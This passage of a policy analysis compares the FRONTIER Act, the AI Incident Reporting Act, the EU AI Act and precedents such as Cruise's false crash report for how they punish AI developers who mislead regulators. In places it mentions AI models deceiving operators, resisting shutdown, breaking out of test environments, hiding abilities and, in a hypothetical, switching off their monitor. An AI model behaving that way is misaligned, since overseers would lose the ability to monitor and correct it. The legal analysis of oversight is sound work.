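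Obernolte's case for a single national law is that it would give developers "clear rules of the road", as he put it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). For false confidential summaries, the effect would depend on what the developer did:

- **A deliberate lie.** The developer would be in more danger than under state law. Section 1001 would clearly apply, and the executive responsible could go to prison.
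- **A careless falsehood.** Section 1001 wouldn't apply, but the state bans could. Section 4(j) might apply too, but only if courts read a duty of accuracy into it.
- **A true but misleading summary.** The state bans cover it. The federal bill probably wouldn't.

The bill would therefore replace a broad civil rule with a narrow criminal one, unless section 4(j) turned out to fill the gap. But more officials would see the summaries, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. The attorneys general could also sue for the federal penalties themselves.

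General state laws would survive, including the Unfair Competition Law that California is using against OpenAI. New York's crime of false filing would survive too, but developers would no longer have to file internal-use summaries with the state.

The FRONTIER Act's timing could also leave a gap. Section 9 has no delayed start, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the confidential channel, so for up to six months developers might not have to send internal-use summaries to anyone. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) criticizes a similar proposal from OpenAI because neither state laws nor the federal system would be in operation if Congress displaced the state laws before the federal system worked.

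### The missing whistleblower protection

Critics have objected that the FRONTIER Act has no protection for whistleblowers. The objection has some force because the sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, did include such protection, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents to the Under Secretary in confidence. An engineer who had seen a false summary could presumably do the same, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing her for it.

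The sponsors don't appear to have answered this criticism publicly. Section 9 covers disclosures and reports by developers and doesn't mention employees, so it probably leaves California's whistleblower protections in place. California's SB 53 protects covered employees who tell a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. An engineer in a state without such a law would have less protection.

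### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a narrower law that relies more on confidentiality. His *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Commerce Department decide which developers and models to cover. Those developers would have seven days to report certain incidents, including a model trying to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or escape human control. They would also have to report near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious.

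The bill exempts the reports from federal and state public records laws. It also bars their use as evidence in any civil or criminal case against the developer that submitted them, and forbids governments from using the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action. These protections are presumably meant to encourage candour, since a company has less reason to hide an accident if its own report can't be used against it.

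The bill has no false-statement clause, and its restriction on evidence could protect companies that lie. To convict a company under § 1001, prosecutors would normally show the jury the false report. The bill makes an exception for enforcing its own requirements, but that doesn't cover § 1001, so a company could argue that the report is inadmissible even though submitting it was the crime. A court would probably try hard to avoid that result. The protection covers only the developer, so prosecutors might be able to use the report against the executive who wrote it. Moran could remove the doubt by adding an exception for knowingly false reports.

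That would leave the bill's civil penalty of up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A false report might breach the duty to give "a detailed description of the activity". This argument is somewhat stronger than under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill lists what a report must contain and has no separate false-statement rule that a court could contrast with the reporting duty. The Secretary could also inspect records, issue subpoenas and question people under oath, whereas the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no general subpoena power.

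### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. Its main frontier duties included incident reports and outside audits. These duties would have applied to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) describe civil penalties for companies that failed to comply with key obligations.

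The draft would have displaced state laws for only three years, whereas the FRONTIER Act has no time limit. The draft still drew opposition from Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, who said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Her description fits the FRONTIER Act quite well on misleading confidential statements.

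### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Great American AI Act was divided up and never became a single bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that parts of it had cleared the House Science Committee but none had reached the House floor. The AI Incident Reporting Act doesn't appear to have advanced either.

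The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The midterm elections that month gave Democrats control of the next House, and Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. The changes would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models. The roundup doesn't list whistleblower protection among them. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by January 3, 2027 expires, so Trahan would then have to introduce hers again.

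On November 19, Trahan released a summary of the new version, which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Whether the state bans survived would depend on how courts compared the laws. If they went clause by clause, California's ban would probably survive, since it covers misleading confidential summaries and section 4(e) doesn't. If they compared each law as a whole, a judge might find California's SB 53 less protective because it requires no audits and has much lower penalties. The federal law could then preempt the ban along with the rest of SB 53.

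## European fines for misleading answers

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the European Union's AI Act expressly penalises misleading information that a developer gives a regulator in confidence. The fine can reach 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover, and a company can incur it through carelessness alone. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines on August 2, 2026 and sent its first questions to developers three weeks later. It hasn't fined an AI developer yet, but it has fined companies under a similarly worded rule for misleading it in confidential merger filings.

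### Requests for information

The act regulates companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. Its strictest duties generally apply to developers of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

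Article 91 lets the Commission ask a developer for the documents that the act requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to judge whether it is complying. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to specify what information the Commission wants, why, and by when, and to warn the company about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company may answer through its lawyers, but it remains fully responsible for what they supply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the act's enforcement, because the office can't judge compliance without reliable information.

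A precise request removes much of the vagueness that protects the author of a Californian summary. If the Commission asks for the result of every monitoring test since January, the fictional company can't report only its latest 50 runs and claim that nobody told it what to include.

### What the fine covers

The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the act's rules for general-purpose models, ignores a corrective measure or refuses access to a model. It also covers a developer that didn't comply with an Article 91 request for information "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could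 pay up to €600 million.

The word "incomplete" makes this rule broader than the American state bans, which cover an omission only if it makes the rest of a statement misleading. Article 101 also doesn't require the information to be material, so it technically covers a wrong test date. But the Commission must consider how serious the infringement is and keep the fine proportionate, so it would have little reason to pursue a wrong date. The fine falls on the company, and executives don't face prison.

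Article 99(5) sets lower fines for misleading other authorities, such as when the maker of an AI hiring tool gives false information to a national regulator or to one of the private bodies that certify high-risk systems. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The toolmaker could be fined up to 3 percent of turnover for breaking the act's safety rules, so the maximum fine for a lie that hides a breach is smaller than the maximum for the breach itself. Under Article 101, a model developer faces the same maximum for a misleading answer as for the failing it conceals.

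### Whether volunteered information counts

Developers tell the AI Office many things that it hasn't formally requested, and the act doesn't make clear whether they can be fined if this information is misleading. The first half of the clause on information refers to a request under Article 91, but the second half, which covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, doesn't mention one.

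The strongest argument that Article 101 covers volunteered information is that it omits the words "in reply to a request", which limit the fines for misleading information in Article 99(5). But Article 101 puts supplying misleading information in the same clause as failing to comply with a request, which suggests that both concern requests. Article 91 also requires the Commission to warn companies about the fines when it requests information, and a company that volunteers information gets no such warning. Finally, it is hard to call information incomplete when nobody has requested it.

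The wording slightly favours the broader reading, but EU courts expect a penalty to have a clear legal basis, and no court has ruled on this question. The Commission has a safer basis for fines over incident reports, because Article 55 requires developers to report relevant information about serious incidents. A report that hid the cause of an incident could therefore break the act itself, whether or not the Commission had requested it.

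The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send a developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, and to give it at least 21 days to reply. The developer's reply must be "correct, complete and not misleading". The Commission can reopen a case if it relied on misleading information when closing it, and the regulation doesn't say that the information must have been given in response to a request.

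### Model reports under the Code of Practice

The question of volunteered information matters most for the confidential model reports that developers file under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, and signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting duty. Meta hasn't signed and must show compliance in other ways.

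A signatory sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases a model, or up to 15 business days later if it first sends an interim version. The report describes the model and its uses, including any role in building or overseeing other models. It explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It also gives the results of the safety evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Officials receive the report without redactions unless national security law requires them, while the public gets at most a summary. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months.

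This is far more than California requires in an internal-use summary. The random examples are particularly useful because a company can describe its results in flattering terms more easily than it can alter the raw output of a test. Still, five random examples from 200 runs would have only about a 7 percent chance of including any of the three in which the fictional company's model switched off its monitor.

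Because signatories send these reports without waiting for a request, a developer could argue that a misleading one falls outside the clause on information. The Commission could then formally request the report, but that might not settle the matter, because a company that handed over a genuine copy of its old report would have supplied the document requested, even if it contained a false claim. The Commission would do better to ask the company directly whether the claim was true, and why.

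Incident reports under the code are also more detailed than their Californian equivalents. According to Kodama and Chen, they must include a root cause analysis, the chain of events and any corrective measures. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Officials can compare each update's account of events with the previous one.

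### Checking the answers

The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the developer's answers are insufficient to show whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the office's scientific panel. The article also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code.

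The implementing regulation also lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and for any level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can make the company disable logs of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't see which tests they run. An official who doubted the fictional company's report could in principle repeat the monitoring tests. No such evaluation has become public.

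It is unclear whether this power covers a model that a company never releases. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". In October 2026, legal experts disagreed about whether the act applied to that summer's breakouts from test environments, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission can reasonably argue that developers who plan to put a model on the European market must manage its risks before release. It could also ask about an internal model when judging the safety of a released one, since an internal agent might steal the released model's weights. But a developer that kept a model permanently for its own research could contest requests for access and for information.

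Article 78 requires officials and outside experts to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. The European Commission's *Recital 167* explains this as a way to secure "trustful and constructive cooperation". However, when the Commission prepares to fine a developer, that developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file, including documents from other companies, although they may not show those documents to their client. The Commission can also publish information that a company claims is secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must first give the company at least a week to object.

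### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies stopped people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Other requests, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

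The requests were titled "Simple request for information", though commentators have described them as binding. In EU competition law, only a formal decision compels an answer. A company may ignore a simple request, but it can be fined if its reply misleads the Commission. Under Article 91, which doesn't make this distinction, the developer "shall supply" what the Commission requests. In practice, the Commission seems to allow a second chance. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with another, and that the company risks a fine for silence only after that. There is no such grace period for a misleading reply to the first request, so a company unsure of its facts has a reason to wait.

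Virkkunen didn't name the recipients at first. The cash.ch article *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Euronews, the two companies had volunteered documents about the breakouts, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

The companies answered, and on November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

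Ten days after those questions went out, California alleged in its lawsuit that OpenAI had admitted to more than 80 losses of control. The Commission can now compare that figure with whatever OpenAI tells it. If OpenAI gave a lower number, it would have to explain the difference, though the difference wouldn't prove that it had misled anyone, because the Commission may have defined an incident differently. When OpenAI answered California, it couldn't have known that the figure would become public.

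By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fines, formal proceedings or disputes over a particular answer. Before its powers took effect, a group of researchers and campaigners had urged it to use penalties where appropriate, arguing that the system's credibility depended on them. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million under a different law. The Commission may therefore want an unusually clear case before it fines an American developer for the first time.

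### Three misleading merger filings

Merger control offers the closest European precedents. Companies planning a large merger must send the European Commission detailed information about their products and plans, much of it confidential. If they intentionally or negligently supply incorrect or misleading information, the Commission can fine them up to 1 percent of their turnover for each infringement.

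In its 2014 filing on the takeover of WhatsApp, Facebook told the Commission that it couldn't reliably match its users' accounts with WhatsApp accounts automatically. It repeated this when the Commission asked. This mattered because matching the accounts could let Facebook combine what it knew about each person and strengthen its position in advertising and messaging. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced new terms of service that let it link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission investigated and found that automatic matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this.

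Facebook said its errors were unintentional. The Commission let the merger stand, because it had considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts and had approved the deal anyway. It still fined the company for depriving it of relevant information. A misleading answer can therefore lead to a fine even if the truth wouldn't have changed the decision.

In January 2017, while seeking approval to buy LM Wind, a maker of wind turbine blades, General Electric told the European Commission that it was developing no offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. A third party then told the Commission that General Electric was already offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. The Commission needed to know about the project to judge how strong a competitor General Electric would become. The omission also distorted its view of the market in its review of a merger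 between two rivals, Siemens and Gamesa. General Electric withdrew its filing, submitted a complete one and obtained approval in March.

The German company Merck took over **Sigma-Aldrich**, a supplier of laboratory chemicals, in 2015. To win the European Commission's approval, the companies agreed to sell part of Sigma-Aldrich's business to a competitor, and Honeywell bought it. Sigma-Aldrich didn't disclose iCap, a research project on packaging for laboratory chemicals, either in its description of the business for sale or in two replies to the Commission. The project was closely linked to the products being sold, so without it the buyer would have been a weaker competitor. The Commission appears to have learned of iCap from a third party within months of approving the merger.

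| | Facebook | General Electric | Sigma-Aldrich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading filing | August 2014 | January 2017 | 2015 |
| Time until exposure | Two years | About three weeks | Apparently some months |
| Fine | €110 million, May 2017 | €52 million, April 2019 | €7.5 million, May 2021 |
| Time from filing to fine | 2 years 9 months | 2 years 3 months | About 6 years |
| Approximate share of the legal maximum | 22 percent | 5 percent | 12 percent |

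The shares are estimates based on the companies' published revenues, counting two infringements for Facebook, one for General Electric and three for Sigma-Aldrich. The Sigma-Aldrich estimate is the least certain because it uses the company's own sales before the takeover. It would fall to between 1 and 2 percent if the maximum depended on Merck's turnover.

If the Commission fined AI developers 5 to 22 percent of the maximum, a company with a turnover of €20 billion would pay €30 million to €132 million for a misleading answer. That is far more than California's $1 million, but it is still little to pay for hiding something that could delay an important model, especially if the fine comes years later.

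All three cases came to light because someone outside the Commission saw the truth. WhatsApp had to publish its new terms before it could use them, and General Electric had to describe its turbine to potential customers. A developer that uses a model only internally has no customers to tell about it, though it might expose itself later by releasing the model. If it had told the Commission that the model couldn't work unsupervised for more than an hour, and then advertised it as able to work all day, officials would have grounds to investigate.

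But an AI model changes faster than Facebook's accounts did, and the developer could say it added the ability after answering. The Commission would need logs or messages from when the developer answered. It would have enough time to look for them, because it has five years from the misleading answer to impose a fine, and each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit that is normally ten years.

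### When carelessness is enough

The American federal statute punishes only someone who lies knowingly and willfully. Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a company that should have known its answer was wrong. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission didn't need to show that anyone at Facebook had planned to deceive it, because it found that Facebook had been at least negligent.

The AI Act doesn't define negligence, but the EU's Court of Justice explained it in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about fines under data protection law. A company acts at least negligently if it couldn't have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it realised this. The court also held that a regulator needn't show that the company's management took part in the infringement or knew about it. A court would probably apply similar reasoning to the act.

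This would change the outcome for the fictional company whose faulty script recorded three cases of sabotage as passes. The head of safety honestly reported a score of zero, so American prosecutors would have no case against her. The Commission would instead ask what a careful developer would have done before answering. If the company normally had a second team repeat important tests and skipped that step to meet the deadline, it was probably negligent. If it had checked the script in the usual way and the fault was very hard to find, it probably wasn't negligent.

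The negligence standard also helps the Commission when knowledge is spread across a large company. The Commission wouldn't have to find one person who both knew the truth and sent the false answer. It could argue that a company answering an official question about its tests should have asked the people who ran them.

California's good-faith exemption already has some of this effect, but the burden of proof may differ. A Californian developer would probably have to show that its statement was reasonable, whereas the Commission must prove negligence before imposing a fine.

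### The risk of defensive answers

The main objection to punishing negligence is that companies will answer defensively. An engineer who suspects that a model hides its abilities may have only two odd test results and a hunch. Officials would benefit from hearing about them early, but a lawyer worried about a fine for incorrect information may remove the passage until the company is sure. The answer might then be accurate but much less useful. The lawyer could also send thousands of pages so that nobody can call the answer incomplete.

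Mondaq advises developers to put their answers through "thorough internal review and verification" before submitting them. The rule should encourage this for factual claims, such as the number of failed tests. The drawbacks are greater for early warnings, since careful review takes time and tends to remove speculation.

The word "incomplete" gives the Commission some protection against narrow answers. If it asked for all evidence of deception, including unconfirmed evidence, the lawyer who deleted the engineer's hunch would increase the company's risk of a fine. The engineer could safely say that she had two odd results and didn't know what they meant, because that would be true even if her suspicion was wrong. Companies are most exposed when they claim more certainty than they have. If Virkkunen is right that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, an honest answer about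 the number of incidents would admit this. That admission would invite questions about whether the company was monitoring its models as the act requires, so some companies may prefer to give a confident number.

The objection is stronger for volunteered information. If Article 101 covers it, a company can avoid being fined for an incorrect early warning by saying nothing until asked. The Commission could reduce this incentive to stay silent by announcing that it won't fine companies for honest errors in voluntary reports, and will reserve fines for errors in formal answers and for deliberate deception.

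The Commission could make a similar promise to companies that correct their own mistakes. The AI Act requires it to consider how long an infringement lasted, so a quick correction should lower the fine, but Article 101 doesn't guarantee that it will prevent one. General Electric submitted a complete filing within weeks, before the Commission had approved anything, and still paid €52 million. It corrected its answer only after a third party had spoken to the Commission, so it earned little credit for candour. A developer that finds an error before anyone else can't yet be sure of better treatment.

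## Cruise's false crash report

In November 2024, Cruise, a self-driving car company controlled by General Motors (GM), admitted filing a false report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. The case is the closest precedent for an AI developer misleading a safety regulator about its own system. The report said that a driverless Cruise taxi had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, but left out that the car then dragged her about 20 feet.

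A standing NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise gives the deadlines at the time of the crash. A company had to file a first report within one calendar day and update it on the tenth day. If it later received significant new information, it had to file another update by the middle of the following month. The form asked for a narrative of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

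### What Cruise knew by the morning

The fullest account is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report (Cruise, 2024), which Cruise commissioned and then filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But it was working for Cruise and GM and didn't interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also points out that the report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions.

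At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman at a crossing and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision and didn't detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her at about 7 miles per hour.

| Time on October 3 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posts that the car moved after the impact; 77 employees are in the channel |
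| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to a 45-second video, from nine cameras, that shows the dragging |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA, but the video cuts out |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
| About 12:30 p.m. | Cruise telephones the CPUC and doesn't mention the dragging |
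| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its written report with NHTSA, without the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials watch the full video |

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car and didn't mention the Nissan. The communications team had drafted a statement for reporters before anyone on the team knew about the dragging. It said that the car stopped completely right after the impact. Staff kept giving reporters that statement into the afternoon, hours after senior leaders had learned it was wrong.

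### The briefing and the written reports

NHTSA asked in advance how the car had moved after the impact and whether Cruise could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. At a preparatory meeting, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer, but planned to play the full video and wait for officials to ask.

Wood played the video from his home computer over a bad connection. The video kept freezing or going blank, and he paused it after the impact to take questions and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise described the part the officials had missed. Andrew Rubenstein, a Cruise lawyer who attended, told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car started moving again.

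Wood also said, or agreed with an official who said, that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, when firefighters had told Cruise to keep the car still. The remark was true, but it could have led the officials to believe the car had never moved.

A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the written report. He sent it for approval to a communications director and two lawyers, Fenrick and Rubenstein, who both knew about the dragging by then. The revisions changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

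The ten-day report repeated the omission because of a misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident, "in particular, any status on the ped". One colleague replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported that there were no updates. No lawyer checked the report. Cruise first described the dragging in a written crash report to NHTSA on November 3, after GM urged it to.

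Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video an hour before filing the false report, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to hide the dragging. The argument explains less well why the report omitted the dragging, since two lawyers who knew about it had received a draft that didn't mention it. Some employees said they thought the form covered only the collision, but Quinn Emanuel rejected that reading because the form expressly asked for post-crash details.

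### How each agency found out

NHTSA learned about the dragging by watching the video it had requested, according to its announcement of the consent order. One of its officials raised the omission with Cruise on October 13, and the agency opened an investigation three days later.

The city officials found out on the first day because their video played properly. When a fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, Cruise replayed the video as many as six times and confirmed that it had. The next day, Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, told a Forbes reporter that he understood the car had dragged the woman. Forbes published the claim on October 6.

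The DMV and Cruise still disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed at the October 3 briefing. The department says the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended recalled Wood playing the full video, though with glitches, and a forensic check of his computer was inconclusive. Nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Employees later told Quinn Emanuel that they had heard second-hand of a participant saying the company had "dodged a bullet".

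The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, which it doesn't name in its order. On October 10, the DMV asked Cruise for video from all nine cameras. Three days later, Cruise showed officials a nine-minute compilation from six cameras, without the angles that showed the movement most clearly. The officials objected that this wasn't the video they had seen before, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second version the same day.

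The CPUC received the video on October 19, when Cruise answered a formal request for data. In its written answer, Cruise said that the car had pulled out of its lane, but not that a woman was underneath it. A Cruise employee says he offered on October 3 to show the video, but the CPUC analyst he spoke to denies it.

### The charge and who faced it

Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge follows the wording of 18 U.S.C. § 1519, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. Section 1519 carries a maximum prison sentence of 20 years, compared with five for most offences under § 1001.

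Section 1519 also covers records that someone falsifies before an investigation begins, if they do so in contemplation of one. That matters because Cruise filed its first report almost two weeks before NHTSA opened its investigation.

Courts have applied § 1519 to omissions. In *United States v. Lanham* (2010), the Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions of jail officers whose incident reports left out their part in exposing a prisoner to an assault. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* explains that Cruise's report was inaccurate and incomplete because NHTSA required post-crash details and the report left out the dragging.

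An AI developer that deliberately left a failed test out of a report to a federal agency could face the same charge, although the omission would be easier to defend if nobody had specified what the report must contain. Like § 1001, the statute concerns federal matters, so it probably wouldn't cover an internal-use summary that goes only to a state office.

Cruise accepted responsibility for the charge under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid a trial if it meets certain conditions. It agreed to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year for three years. By admitting the offence, it accepted that it had acted with intent. Ten months earlier, its own law firm had found no proof of an intention to mislead. The agreement is weak evidence that prosecutors could have convicted Cruise at trial, because no jury tested the evidence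 and a company in Cruise's position had good reasons to settle even if it thought it could win.

Prosecutors charged only the company. The consent order also releases Cruise's current and former directors, officers and employees from NHTSA's civil penalties over its crash reports, once Cruise has paid and the order has expired. Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and Cruise fired nine executives. The Justice Department gave Cruise credit for making sure that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there.

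### The fines and the lost permits

| Authority | Sanction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Suspension of driverless permits | October 2023 |
| CPUC | $112,500 settlement | 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty and at least two years of extra reporting | September 2024 |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement | November 2024 |

The three payments total about $2.1 million. Cruise had first offered the CPUC $75,000. Fortune (2024) put the possible fine at $1.5 million. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the final figure as $112,500. Courthouse News called the criminal punishment "relatively light" and attributed the leniency to Cruise's internal investigation and cooperation.

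Carmakers have paid far more than Cruise for misleading NHTSA. According to the Justice Department, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion in 2014, and GM itself agreed to forfeit $900 million the following year (*U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*). Both companies had also misled consumers about dangerous faults in their cars, whereas Cruise's false report concerned one crash.

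The suspension cost Cruise much more than the fines did. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the CPUC also suspended Cruise's permit. Cruise then stopped its driverless service in every city, recalled 950 vehicles and cut 24 percent of its workforce. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company since 2016. Even the settlement with the injured woman, which Claims Journal puts at $8 million or more, was almost four times the three payments combined.

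The omission may not account for all of these consequences. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit both because the car had behaved dangerously and because Cruise had failed to disclose it. Cruise might have lost the permit even if it had been candid, though perhaps for less time. GM attributed its later decision to the cost of expanding the service and to growing competition. Still, officials were angry about the briefing, and one from the California Highway Patrol told Cruise that they felt "punked".

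The suspension also gave Cruise a reason to investigate itself, because to get its permits back, it had to explain to the DMV why it hadn't shared complete data at first. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension. It later made witnesses available to federal prosecutors and gave them some privileged documents.

California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over an AI developer. Companies don't need a permit to use their own models internally, so the office has none to suspend. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is closer to Cruise's fines than to what Cruise lost when it lost its permits.

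### Why the omission was provable

The video established what had happened. Cruise's car recorded the crash automatically, and NHTSA asked for the recording the next morning. An AI developer may have equally good evidence in its test logs or in records of what its agents did, but California doesn't require the developer to submit that evidence with an internal-use summary.

The words "post-crash details" on the form made clear what Cruise should have written. Without them, Cruise could have argued that a crash report covers only the crash. SB 53 sets no such form, so a developer that leaves a failed test out of a Californian summary can make a similar argument.

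Cruise's internal messages showed who knew about the dragging. An AI developer's staff probably leave similar messages, but investigators need a reason to demand them. Memories are harder to recover than messages. Quinn Emanuel didn't learn about two of the remote operators who had monitored the crash until after the layoffs, and one declined an interview while the other didn't respond.

Such messages might also show that nobody saw anything wrong with the omission. Dan Luu, who published a condensed version of Quinn Emanuel's report, thinks the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry and that Cruise was probably more transparent than most large companies. If he is right, some AI developers may send misleading summaries without planning to deceive anyone. The threat of a fine would do little to prevent that unless it made them check their reports more carefully.

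Finally, several agencies were looking into the same crash, and the DMV learned from one of them what Cruise hadn't told it. Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect, officials in three states will receive internal-use summaries and may be able to compare them. But sharing information exposed Cruise's omission because another agency already knew that the car had moved again. If a developer sends all three states the same misleading summary, comparing the copies won't reveal what is missing.

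## False safety reports at Volkswagen and Davis-Besse

NHTSA caught Cruise's omission within two weeks because it already had the video. Volkswagen and FirstEnergy, the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, deceived American regulators about things that officials had not seen. Both companies eventually faced severe penalties, but before then Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel cars that broke emissions limits, and FirstEnergy kept a damaged reactor running for about six weeks longer than the regulator had wanted.

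### How the cars recognised the test

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model year. The manufacturer tests the car in a laboratory on a dynamometer, a set of rollers, while a driver follows a published sequence of speeds. The California Air Resources Board issues separate approvals for cars sold in the state.

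In its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted how it cheated on emissions tests. In about 2006, supervisors realised that the company couldn't build a diesel engine that met strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attracted enough American buyers. Engineers instead wrote software that recognised the published sequence of speeds used in the test. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Such software is a defeat device under American law, and the EPA doesn't certify cars that have one. Some engineers objected, but in November 2006 a supervisor approved the software and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

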